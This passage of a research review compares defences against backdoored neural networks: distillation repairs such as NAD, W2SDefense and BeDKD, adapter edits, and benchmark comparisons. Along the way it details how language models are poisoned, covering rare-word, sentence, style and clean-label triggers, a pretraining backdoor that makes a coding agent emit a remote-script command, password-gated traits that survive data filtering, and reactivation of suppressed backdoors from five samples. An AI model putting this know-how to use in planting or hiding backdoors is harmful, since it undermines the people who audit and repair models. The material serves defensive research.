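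A shortage of clean data was not the main cause of the collapse. On CIFAR-10 with the Trojan watermark, Zeng and colleagues found that NAD's accuracy was 56.84% with 5,000 images, 46.8% with 2,500 and 36.14% with 100, so most of the loss was already present with the largest set. The signs were not too difficult either, because fine-pruning reached more than 99% accuracy against every attack after fine-tuning the same network on 4,000 of the clean images. Flipping probably made NAD's results on signs somewhat worse, and a defender should turn it off for any data in which left and right matter. But the learning rate, beta or both better explain most of the collapse.

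### An experiment to isolate the effect

Research on ordinary distillation shows one way to isolate the effect of augmentation. In *What Makes a “Good” Data Augmentation in Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Lohit and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed only the student's augmentation, so they could attribute differences in the results to augmentation. They tested options ranging from no augmentation through flip, crop and cutout to mixup and CutMix. On CIFAR-100, the student's test loss had a correlation of 0.96 with a measure of the spread in the teacher's outputs.

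To test how augmentation affects backdoor repair, a researcher would take one network poisoned by one attack, fine-tune a single teacher, and freeze it. Every student would start from the same poisoned weights and use the same clean images, beta, learning rate and number of updates. Only the student's augmentation would change: none, crop with black borders, crop with mirrored borders, flip, a 3 by 3 cutout, a 9 by 9 cutout or mixup. NAD normally fine-tunes its teacher with the same augmentations as the student, so without a fixed teacher, both the teacher and the student's augmentation would change.

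Each condition would need a second run with beta set to zero, which is fine-tuning without a teacher. If crop lowered the ASR by the same amount in both runs, its effect would not depend on the teacher. Each run would also need repeating with several random seeds. Li and colleagues' results for BadNets were 18% with no cutout, 28% with a small square and 17% with a large one. Without repeats, a ten-point gap like this could come from the cutout or from chance.

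Testing the flipping argument on traffic signs requires one more condition, in which the researcher flips the images and corrects their labels to match. A mirrored "turn left" sign would be labelled "turn right", and signs whose mirror image isn't a real sign would not be flipped. If accuracy collapsed with ordinary flipping but not with corrected labels, Zeng and colleagues would be right. If it collapsed in both cases, and also with no flipping at all, something else in the recipe would have to be the cause, and the obvious next step would be to repeat the test at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

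## Teacher-guided repair of language models

A text backdoor can have a trigger that no reader would notice. Some attackers insert a rare word such as "mn" or "cf", which looks odd, while others insert an ordinary sentence. Others rewrite the text with a particular sentence structure or turn it into something like a poem, which leaves no added word for a defender to find.

Large language models also take a lot of compute to fine-tune in full, so many users instead rely on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A backdoor in the frozen weights stays there, and the adapter has to counteract it. Backdoors planted through an adapter can be just as persistent. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ASRs after clean fine-tuning of 99.7% on Qwen2.5-7B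 and 99.8% on Gemma-2-9B, both open models.

A clean teacher, however, is much easier to obtain for text than for images. Li and colleagues' independent image teachers were inaccurate because they had to learn everything from the small clean set. For text, the defender can download a small language model such as BERT or GPT-2 from its official source and fine-tune it on clean examples. Because the model is already pretrained on general text, it only has to learn the task from those examples.

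### A small clean teacher for a large poisoned model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, introduced W2SDefense. The defender fine-tunes all of BERT's weights on the clean set, then uses BERT to guide a much larger poisoned model, which learns only through an adapter. An extra layer on BERT converts its final hidden state (the list of numbers its last layer computes for a text) to the same length as the student's. The student then minimises three terms:

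$$L=\alpha L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\Vert\,P_S)+\gamma\,\lVert h_T-h_S\rVert_2^2$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The middle term measures how far the student's output probabilities $P_S$ are from the teacher's $P_T$, with both smoothed by a temperature $\tau$. The last term is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's final hidden states.

Zhao and colleagues poisoned three open models, LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, and repaired them on three datasets. CR contains product reviews, and SST-2 (film reviews) and AG News (news articles) were described earlier. The ASRs in the table are averages over the three models.

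| Task | Trigger | LoRA on clean data | W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 97.5% | 5.2% |
| SST-2 | Inserted sentence | 91.1% | 10.2% |
| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 19.8% | 15.7% |
| CR | Rare word | 95.4% | 5.8% |
| CR | Inserted sentence | 94.0% | 11.2% |
| CR | Sentence structure | 20.3% | 13.5% |
| AG News | Rare word | 93.4% | 7.7% |
| AG News | Inserted sentence | 93.9% | 16.6% |
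| AG News | Sentence structure | 89.2% | 33.6% |

The teacher greatly weakened the backdoors that clean LoRA training had failed to remove, except for the structure trigger on AG News, which still worked on 46.8% of stories in Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because backdoors are harder to unlearn when there are more than two classes. Clean accuracy was never more than three points lower than with clean LoRA training.

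Most of the improvement came from matching hidden states. Against the inserted-sentence attack on SST-2, classification loss alone left an average ASR of 91.1%. Adding the output term reduced it only to 81.3%, while adding the hidden-state term instead reduced it to 14.6%. All three terms together reduced it to 10.3%, but only Qwen2.5 benefited from the output term, and the other two models had a slightly lower ASR without it.

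This seems to contradict NAD, where matching raw activations preserved the backdoor. But NAD's teacher began as a copy of the student, whereas BERT's hidden states don't start out similar to LLaMA3's, so the student has to reorganise its last layer to match them. Matching outputs requires much less change, since the poisoned model already labels clean text correctly.

The method also worked with GPT-2 as the teacher, leaving attack success rates (ASRs) of 0% to 4.6% for the rare-word trigger on SST-2. For Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the ASR was between 2.2% and 6.4%, but the paper's figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to its LLaMA3 results, probably because of a copying error. On a summarising task, the ASR fell from 95.62% to 0.19%.

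For classification, though, a defender with a good teacher may not need the student. In *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a BERT trained on clean data classified 91.97% of SST-2 reviews and 93.96% of AG News stories correctly. W2SDefense's repaired models reached 94% to 97% on SST-2, so the large model was worth repairing for that task. They reached only 90% to 93% on AG News, where the small teacher could well have been the better classifier, although the two papers may have used different amounts of training data. Repair has a clearer purpose for tasks BERT can't do, such as open-ended writing.

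W2SDefense also assumes that the downloaded teacher is clean, but an attacker could have poisoned the web text used to pretrain it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 described a study (*AI模型越大越容易被投毒？*, 2026) in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made a coding agent produce a command to run a remote script, and it survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be about 8% per attempt. Larger models were more vulnerable, which slightly favours a small teacher.

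### Using a poisoned teacher as a bad example

BeDKD (unrelated to the similarly named BDEKD) is Wu and colleagues' own method, and it needs no clean teacher. The defender has the poisoned model, a few hundred clean examples, and the training set in which the poisoned examples are hidden.

1. Give the clean examples wrong labels.
2. Copy the poisoned model and train the copy on these wrong labels, while keeping its outputs and final hidden states close to the original's. The copy forgets the ordinary task but mostly keeps the backdoor.
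3. Run the untrusted training set through both models. Where their predictions barely differ, treat the example as poisoned, and collect 32 of these.
4. Make a fresh copy of the poisoned model, the student, and freeze the original as its teacher.
5. Train the student to match the labels and the teacher on clean text, then to move away from both on the 32 exposed examples. Alternate between the two for 50 epochs.

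In step 3, Wu and colleagues compare the models by averaging the absolute difference between their probabilities across the classes. Suppose the poisoned model gives a clean film review a 95% probability of being positive, while the badly trained copy gives it 10%. The difference is 0.85 for both "positive" and "negative", so the average is 0.85. If a trigger makes both models predict "negative", with probabilities of 99% and 97%, the average is 0.02. A text counts as poisoned if its average difference is below 0.1.

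In step 5, the same loss appears with opposite signs:

$$L_{\text{clean}}=\lambda L_{\text{label}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{teacher}},\qquad L_{\text{exposed}}=-\big[\lambda L_{\text{label}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{teacher}}\big]$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the classification loss, $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures the distance from the teacher's outputs and final hidden states, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The attacker chose the label on an exposed example, so training the model away from that label weakens the backdoor.

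A poisoned teacher is useful here because the defender knows when to trust it. It performs the ordinary task well on clean text, while its response to exposed text is what the student should unlearn. Without exposed text, little in the training would change the student, which is why Pang and colleagues randomised some of their student's weights.

Wu and colleagues' ablation on SST-2 bears this out. These are average ASRs over six attacks:

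| Training | Without exposed examples | With exposed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.53% | 24.36% |
| Ordinary distillation from the poisoned model | 92.91% | 43.28% |
| Alternating distillation (BeDKD) | – | 1.79% |

Ordinary distillation was worse than fine-tuning in both columns, so imitating this teacher helps preserve the backdoor. Using the exposed examples lowered the ASR by more than 40 points with either kind of training, and reversing the loss on them removed nearly all of the remaining ASR.

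The search for poisoned examples is less accurate for subtle triggers. It missed none of the examples with rare words or an inserted sentence, but it missed 42% of those with a structural trigger and 50% of those in a poetic style. Missing half hardly matters because the method needs only 32 examples. False alarms matter more. For the style attack, the search wrongly flagged 1.49% of clean examples, so if 10% of the training set were poisoned, about 7 of the 32 selected examples would be clean. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 24 would be clean, and the student would be learning to avoid correct answers. Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 10% and 5%, where the method worked well. A defender who suspects a lower rate could use a stricter threshold, but would miss more poisoned text.

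BeDKD's lowest ASRs may also mean that the trigger still affects the model but now pushes it away from the attacker's target. When the triggers were rare words, the repaired SST-2 classifier had an ASR of 0% and a clean accuracy of 90.14%. A classifier that gets about a tenth of ordinary reviews wrong should label some triggered positive reviews negative even if the trigger has no effect. This one labelled none negative, which suggests that the trigger now pushes its answer towards "positive". The same happened on OLID, the dataset of offensive posts, where the ASR was also 0% and accuracy was only 80.81%. An attacker who knew this could use the old trigger to get the opposite answer. A researcher could test for the effect by adding the trigger to negative reviews and counting how many the model labels positive.

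The loss does not prevent such an overcorrection, because the penalty keeps falling as the student's probability for the attacker's label approaches zero. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* has a separate category for a related outcome, "reroute", in which the original trigger sets off the second backdoor's action after the defender's training.

### Which text backdoors survive

Wu and colleagues compared BeDKD with W2SDefense and ordinary fine-tuning on six attacks. To add the attribute trigger, a language model trained to write in a particular tone, such as toxic or positive, continues the original text. To add the rephrasing trigger, GPT-3.5 paraphrases the text. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair.

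| Trigger | Fine-tuning, SST-2 | W2SDefense, SST-2 | W2SDefense, OLID | W2SDefense, AG News | BeDKD, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 63.06% | 21.17% | 10.83% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Inserted sentence | 72.07% | 55.63% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 66.22% | 40.09% | 10.00% | 0.39% | 2.48% |
| Poetic style | 55.50% | 27.48% | 47.10% | 10.37% | 4.86% |
| Attribute | 95.05% | 4.96% | 10.65% | 2.42% | 0.23% |
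| GPT-3.5 rephrasing | 47.30% | 14.19% | 20.81% | 5.21% | 3.15% |
| Average | 66.53% | 27.25% | 17.61% | 3.34% | 1.79% |

BeDKD also averaged 1.27% on OLID and 0.81% on AG News. Its advantage over W2SDefense is large, but the comparison was run by BeDKD's creators, and the two methods had different resources. BeDKD used 640 clean reviews for SST-2 and could search the poisoned training set. W2SDefense had no poisoned data, but Wu and colleagues gave it 100,000 reviews from IMDB, another film-review dataset. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training data can use W2SDefense but not BeDKD.

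The poisoned models in this comparison were also BERTs, like W2SDefense's teacher, so the comparison didn't test W2SDefense in the setting it was designed for, where a weak teacher repairs a stronger student. Wu and colleagues also tested BeDKD on BERT-large and RoBERTa, where it left ASRs below 5%, but both models are far smaller than LLaMA3.

As with images, the attack alone doesn't predict the result. W2SDefense did worst against the inserted sentence "I watched this 3D movie" on SST-2, yet removed the same trigger completely on AG News. The sentence fits naturally into a film review but not a news story, so the backdoor on SST-2 may have shared more features with the ordinary task. The clean data also differed, because W2SDefense used 8,000 stories from AG News for that dataset but text from other collections for SST-2 and OLID.

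Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on AG News. W2SDefense left an average ASR of 33.6% against the structure trigger in their tests, compared with 0.39% in Wu and colleagues' tests. On SST-2, it left 10.2% against the inserted sentence in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 55.63% in Wu and colleagues'. The two papers used different models, clean data and training, so neither set of numbers can be attributed to the attack alone.

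The style trigger was BeDKD's worst case on all three datasets and W2SDefense's worst on two. It may be hard to remove because a style changes the whole text, including some of the features a classifier needs to judge tone. This may not be the full explanation, since the attribute trigger also changes tone, and W2SDefense nearly removed it on SST-2, where fine-tuning had almost no effect.

Whether the attacker changes labels may matter more than the form of the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested rare-token, phrase and style triggers, with and without changed labels. It applied CROW, a fine-tuning defence that uses no teacher, to Qwen2.5-7B. On one dataset, the attack success rate after the defence was 6.4% to 12.8% when the attacker changed the labels, and 63.1% to 90.0% when the labels were left unchanged (clean-label attacks). Results on Gemma-2-9B were similar.

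BeDKD could be especially weak against clean-label attacks, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Its repair moves the student away from the label on each example it identifies as poisoned. In a clean-label attack those labels are correct, so the repair would train the student to avoid correct answers, at least on text with the trigger.

More clean data doesn't necessarily help BeDKD either. With the number of exposed examples fixed at 32, raising the clean set on SST-2 from 80 to 640 examples per class increased the ASR for the style attack from 1.94% to 10.09%, probably because the penalty had less influence on training. The clean text doesn't have to come from the same source. On OLID, BeDKD still reduced the average ASR to 1.54% with text written by GPT-4o, although accuracy was about two points lower than with a human-written substitute. Model-written text is convenient, but it gives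 the model that wrote it some influence over the repair.

### Hidden traits in filtered text

Language models can pass on traits through text that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls can start to prefer owls too. In the original experiments, published by Anthropic, this happened only when teacher and student shared the same base model. A defender could therefore have avoided it by choosing a teacher from another model family, as W2SDefense does.

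In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that this protection is incomplete. They instructed a teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to love a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan and to give short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, or in which another language model detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary concise answers.

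Students trained on them still picked up the preference. After training on answers written by Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Gemma-4-12B only 6%. Models trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction named him 0% of the time. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the transfer, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. Draganov and colleagues also made versions in which the preference appeared only with a password, and the strongest defences failed against those too.

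The finding applies most directly to a defender who uses a suspect model to write the repair examples. Deleting or paraphrasing the visibly bad ones would not make the set trustworthy. The finding is less relevant to W2SDefense's usual setting, where the examples come from human-written datasets and the teacher supplies only predictions and hidden states. BeDKD gives more reason for concern, because the student starts as a copy of its poisoned teacher and matches the teacher's hidden states on clean text. Training would not penalize a second backdoor that is absent from the exposed examples, and matching the teacher might help preserve it.

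A defender may be able to identify the trait that poisoned data carries. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, used the Phantom Transfer data to test GradDiff, a method that identifies the poisoned trait without labelled examples. Audits of the trained student models also detected some of Draganov and colleagues' attacks, but worked less well when a password was needed to trigger the trait.

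### Clean data that activates a poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned examples. A teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained on these sequences alone never answered in German. A student trained on both these and 100,000 clean sequences, written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

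Longer training doesn't explain this. The student still gave no German answers when it trained on the original 5,000 sequences for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Even training on twenty times as many poisoned sequences, with no clean ones, produced at most 4.0% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model in which the trait's strength on the number task is $w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{trigger}}$ with the trigger and $w_{\text{task}}$ without it. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger, the name Michael, always occur together, so training only requires the two weights to add up to 1. If the weights settle at, for example, 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation has little effect. Clean sequences contain the same task without the trait, which forces the task's weight towards 0 and the trigger's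 towards 1.

The effect does not require a teacher or even a language model. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on correctly labelled handwritten 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, along with 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When they put the patch on test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier called 9.8% of them 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

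None of these experiments tested a repair, because the poisoned and clean examples were in the same training set, while a defender usually fine-tunes on clean examples after the poisoning is over. The order matters in the regression model. If the task's weight starts at 0.9 and the trigger's at 0.1, clean training without the trigger would lower the task's weight but leave the trigger's at 0.1, because that weight has no effect on trigger-free examples. The backdoor would neither activate nor disappear. Real networks are more complicated, but the study gives no evidence that clean fine-tuning alone activates a dormant backdoor.

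The risk is greater if some poisoned examples remain in the supposedly clean set. A defender might train a test model on a suspicious batch, find no backdoor, and add the batch to other clean examples of the same task. The clean examples would then provide the contrast that strengthens the trigger. The same applies to anyone who retrains on a filtered dataset when the filter has missed a few poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and a defender would normally look for such examples when building a repair set.

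### Cleaning adapters without a teacher

Since many attackers plant backdoors in adapters, some recent methods edit the adapter directly instead of training it to match a teacher. Antipov's (2026) news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes two from October 2026. One finds the directions in the adapter's weights that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them without retraining, which lowered ASRs from nearly 100% to below 10%. The other acts during the original training, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model. It adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the defender then switches off by setting a single parameter to zero. In most tests, this lowered the ASR from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

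Antipov also describes a method from March for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean model for comparison. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for internal components that all the backdoors affect. Suppressing those components and fine-tuning briefly on ordinary tasks should weaken the unknown backdoor too.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the original base model as a reference, on the assumption that only the adapter is poisoned. The researchers found that a backdoor distorts the adapter's directions relative to the base model. Their method realigns these directions layer by layer without changing the base model. Building the correction took less than 20 seconds in all their tests. Yige Li and Xixiang Lyu worked on both LoRA-Patch and NAD.

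*Lethe* (2025) is closer to W2SDefense. In both, the defender trains a clean model on a small dataset, but *Lethe* merges that model's weights with the poisoned model's instead of using it as a teacher.

A quick edit may only suppress the backdoor. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tried to reactivate the backdoor in adapters cleaned by such edits, using only five training samples. After one epoch, the ASR returned to 91.7–100% for most methods, including LoRA-Patch and the October projection method. Fu and Gao's own strongest single edit kept it to 48.7%, but it reached 100% for every method after a second epoch. The cleaned adapters also started with a much lower loss on the backdoor task than adapters learning it from scratch, in one case by a factor of 5.7, so much of the backdoor must have remained. All of these methods edit weights. The same five-sample test would show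 whether W2SDefense or BeDKD removes more of the backdoor from a student model than these edits do.

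## What independent comparisons show

Most of the results so far come from researchers promoting their own methods. Li and colleagues invented NAD, and many of the others who tested it were introducing a competitor, including Zeng and colleagues (I-BAU), Huo and Wolter (NT-ML), and Wei and colleagues (D3). Even without meaning to be unfair, researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with, and NAD is sensitive to its settings. Two large comparisons are less prone to this problem because they tested many defences under shared rules without adding a new one.

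### One configuration for every attack

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks against nine defences, including NAD, across four image datasets, five networks and five poisoning rates, for about 8,000 combinations in all. The benchmark isn't perfectly neutral, since Wu (not the Wu behind BeDKD) also helped to develop DBD, one of the nine defences. But DBD benefited little from this, as it lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points in the 5% tests below.

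Each defence kept one configuration throughout. For NAD, this was a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, squared activations, and betas of 500, 1,000 and 1,000 at the three depths. According to the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu and colleagues used the inventor's recommended value where there was one. Otherwise they chose a value that roughly reproduced the published result and kept it for every other test. They did not search for the best settings in each case, because a real defender has no rule for finding them. They also argue that sensitivity to settings should count against a method.

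The table below gives their CIFAR-10 results for PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. SSBA hides a string of text in each image, so its trigger differs from image to image. Before repair, the ASRs ranged from 85.50% to 99.61% with 5% of the images poisoned, and from 89.73% to 99.92% with 10%.

| Attack | 5% poisoned: ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | Accuracy, NAD | 10% poisoned: ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | Accuracy, NAD |
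|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.49% | 4.73% | 91.03% | 1.48% | 2.14% | 89.87% |
| Blend | 98.78% | 99.06% | 93.10% | 96.11% | 97.69% | 92.17% |
| Clean-label | 96.34% | 97.62% | 92.74% | 11.34% | 11.28% | 90.54% |
| SIG | 96.42% | 96.98% | 92.49% | 2.37% | 10.66% | 90.02% |
| Smooth | 93.62% | 94.23% | 92.98% | 78.44% | 47.83% | 92.37% |
| SSBA | 87.46% | 88.63% | 92.49% | 74.79% | 77.40% | 91.91% |
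| Input-aware | 89.34% | 97.12% | 93.07% | 1.72% | 1.68% | 93.18% |
| WaNet | 31.32% | 50.40% | 93.31% | 17.10% | 22.98% | 93.17% |
| Average | 74.72% | 78.60% | 92.65% | 35.42% | 33.96% | 91.65% |

With 5% of the images poisoned, NAD removed BadNets, cut WaNet's success rate by half at most, and left the other six backdoors working on at least 88% of triggered images. The input-aware backdoor's success rate rose from 90.20% before repair to 97.12% after it. Clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point on average, so a defender checking it would not have noticed these failures.

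The pruning method ANP removed these backdoors using a clean set of the same size. It left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.96%, but lowered accuracy by more than five points.

### Does the teacher help?

Li and colleagues' main claim was that a student guided by a fine-tuned teacher ends up much cleaner than a network that is only fine-tuned. In the 5% tests above, NAD did slightly worse than fine-tuning against all eight attacks. The other networks gave a similar result. These are averages over the same eight attacks:

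| Network | 5% poisoned: ASR before repair | Fine-tuning | NAD | Accuracy lost with NAD | 10% poisoned: fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 94.2% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 0.2 points | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| VGG-19 | 71.9% | 48.9% | 56.2% | 0.8 points | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 68.0% | 39.0% | 41.5% | 0.6 points | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 43.6% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 1.4 points | 14.1% | 15.0% |
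| MobileNetV3-Large | 78.5% | 12.5% | 18.0% | 1.6 points | 8.4% | 7.4% |

With 5% of the images poisoned, NAD left a higher ASR than fine-tuning in 33 of the 40 pairs of network and attack. With 10% poisoned, it was higher in 19 of 40, about what chance would produce. Many of the gaps are only a point or two, and each figure comes from a single run. Wu and colleagues repeated some of their tests with five random seeds and found little variation for most defences, but those repeats did not include NAD.

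The teacher's short training may be part of the reason. The teacher gets about 100 weight updates from ten epochs on 2,500 images in batches of 256, compared with about 400 in Li and colleagues' recipe. The fine-tuning baseline ran for 100 epochs, so the student was probably imitating a network that had changed less than the baseline had. Han and colleagues' tests on encoders also produced students that were worse than their teachers.

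Differences in the strength of the repair may be another reason. NAD removed the largest share of the backdoors on MobileNet and EfficientNet, the two networks that lost the most accuracy. On PreAct-ResNet18, which lost almost none, 83% of the original ASR remained. Li and colleagues' repairs lowered accuracy by 2.66 points and left about 7% of the original ASR. This fits the earlier suggestion that a stronger repair disturbs the network more and removes more of the backdoor. Five networks are not much evidence, though, and EfficientNet is a poor example. It classified only about 64% of clean images correctly, and some attacks did not work on it even before repair. BadNets, for example, had an ASR of only 5.89%.

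### Why more poisoning can make repair easier

For all eight backdoors, the ASR after NAD was lower with 10% of the images poisoned than with 5%. In an extended *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that as the poisoning rate increases from 0.1%, the ASR after NAD first rises and then drops sharply. The same happens with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse.

The first part of the curve is easy to explain, because a very low poisoning rate may not create a backdoor. At 0.1%, BadNets had an ASR of 1.23% with no defence. To explain the drop, Wu and colleagues looked at how well the poisoned network already fitted the clean set. In the clean-label attack, it classified 99% of the clean images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning therefore had more errors to correct at 10% and probably changed the weights more.

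The 92% probably has a simpler cause. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 aeroplanes, exactly 10% of the training set, so a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of the images alters every aeroplane. The network is then trained on no ordinary ones. Before repair, its accuracy on test images was 84.59%, compared with 93.29% at the lower poisoning rate, a drop close to what losing a whole class would cause. The gap is similar for SIG (84.48% against 93.64%). Fine-tuning then supplies ordinary aeroplanes for the first time, and the network has to change a great deal to classify them correctly.

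If this is right, the ASRs for these two attacks are low at 10% because the attacker has poisoned the entire target class, which few real attackers could do. The same effect may also help explain why SIG survived NAD in Zhang and colleagues' tests but not in Li and colleagues', where the attacker had poisoned 80% of the target class.

The explanation doesn't account for every result. On VGG-19, SIG kept an ASR of 99.18% after NAD at the 10% rate, although that network had lost just as much accuracy. The input-aware backdoor's ASR fell from 97.12% to 1.68% between the two rates, even though its network's clean accuracy before repair was nearly the same at both.

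The 99% figure points to another weakness of the usual test. The clean set in *BackdoorBench* is a sample of the training data, so the poisoned network has already learned most of those images. It should make more errors on new images of the same kind, so fine-tuning on them should repair it more. Abad and colleagues recommend that defences use new images anyway, because someone who downloads a model rarely has its training data. Adding more clean images may not be enough. In the fine-tuning test described earlier, Wei and colleagues used all the clean images they had, and only the BadNets backdoor weakened.

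### The disagreement over Blend

The studies' results differ most for the Blend attack. Its ASR after NAD was 13.02% or less in the three studies compared earlier, but 97.69% and 99.06% in *BackdoorBench*. The choice of trigger image can't explain the whole gap, because *BackdoorBench* used the same Hello Kitty cartoon as Zeng and colleagues.

Their repairs reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Zeng and colleagues' network lost 7.3 points, while Wu and colleagues' networks lost 1.3 points at the 10% poisoning rate and 0.6 at 5%. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* also reports a successful repair, in which NAD left an ASR of 3.4% and lowered accuracy by about eight points. The betas in that study overlapped with those in *BackdoorBench*, so beta alone probably doesn't explain the differences. The learning rate could, but none of these studies varied it while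 holding the rest of the recipe fixed.

Wei and colleagues report 97.69% for Blend, 2.14% for BadNets after NAD, and 96.11% for Blend after fine-tuning. All three figures match those in *BackdoorBench* to the second decimal place. Wei co-wrote both papers, so the figures almost certainly come from the same runs, or from reruns of the same code with the same random seed, and count as one experiment rather than independent confirmation. The comparison with D3 also favors D3 somewhat, because NAD had one fixed configuration that barely altered the network, while D3 is designed to alter it a lot.

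### Larger datasets and default settings

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, including NAD, using the default settings in each defence's official code. The experiments covered five attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor) and four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16).

NAD did well on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, it and PDB, a defence that plants a protective backdoor during training, had the best combination of accuracy and ASR. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, NAD was the best overall. The averages there, over all networks and attacks, were:

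| Images poisoned | ASR after NAD | Accuracy after NAD | Accuracy after BadExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 68.3% | 82.4% |
| 0.5% | 32.0% | 65.1% | 81.0% |
| 1% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 82.1% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 61.8% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 62.1% | 80.1% |

BadExpert tends to preserve accuracy but does little against the backdoors, so its column roughly shows how accurate the networks were before repair. By that measure, NAD lowered accuracy by about 14 points even on clean networks, which defenders will sometimes repair when they can't tell whether a model is poisoned. NAD's low average ASR here therefore came from a repair that damaged accuracy much more than the one in *BackdoorBench*, as in the disagreement over Blend.

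Abad and colleagues couldn't run Narcissus, a clean-label attack, at the higher poisoning rates because each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100. The last two rows therefore leave out the attack they found hardest for defences on this dataset, so the drop in ASR between 1% and 5% poisoning doesn't show that NAD handles heavier poisoning better.

On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images, NAD severely reduced accuracy on all four networks. Most of the other defences also failed, either leaving the ASR high or making the network too inaccurate to use. Only Meta-Sift did well on both measures, with an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80% and an ASR of at most 1%. Unlike NAD, which repairs a trained network, Meta-Sift selects clean data before training.

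Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably understate what several defences can do. Tuning NAD for ImageNet might improve its result. But the settings that work on CIFAR-10 evidently don't carry over to ImageNet, and many other methods probably have the same problem, since researchers tested most published defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

Fine-tuning settings don't necessarily transfer to transformers either. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned ViT-B/16 on clean CIFAR-10 images with the same settings they used for other networks. The ASR for BadNets fell from 94.11% to 8.81%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.58% to 42.00%. They did not report NAD for this network. NAD's teacher would be a fine-tuned copy of the network, so with the same learning rate the student might have had to imitate a badly damaged network.

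Abad and colleagues measured how well settings transfer by calculating how far each defence's ASR deviated from its average across the three datasets. If a defence left ASRs of 10%, 25% and 40%, its average would be 25% and its mean deviation 10 points. The most consistent defences were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB, but a defence's ASR can be consistent because the defence makes the network useless. On ImageNet, I-BAU and Trap and Replace both reduced accuracy to almost zero, and PDB failed completely.

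They also ran BadNets on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 ten times with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them, which is a reason to distrust small differences. Few of the NAD results in earlier sections have comparable repeats.

### Attackers who know the defence

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who designs the backdoor with the defence in mind. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Yet in their introduction they describe defences as "almost never tested" against adaptive attackers. The count is the better guide to how often researchers consider the problem, but it doesn't measure how hard they tried to break their own defences.

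Li and colleagues tested NAD against a centred trigger, which counts as an adaptive attack, though a mild one. The large comparisons don't show how NAD performs against a stronger adaptive attack, because they used existing attacks that weren't designed with NAD in mind.

### Does a low ASR mean the backdoor is gone?

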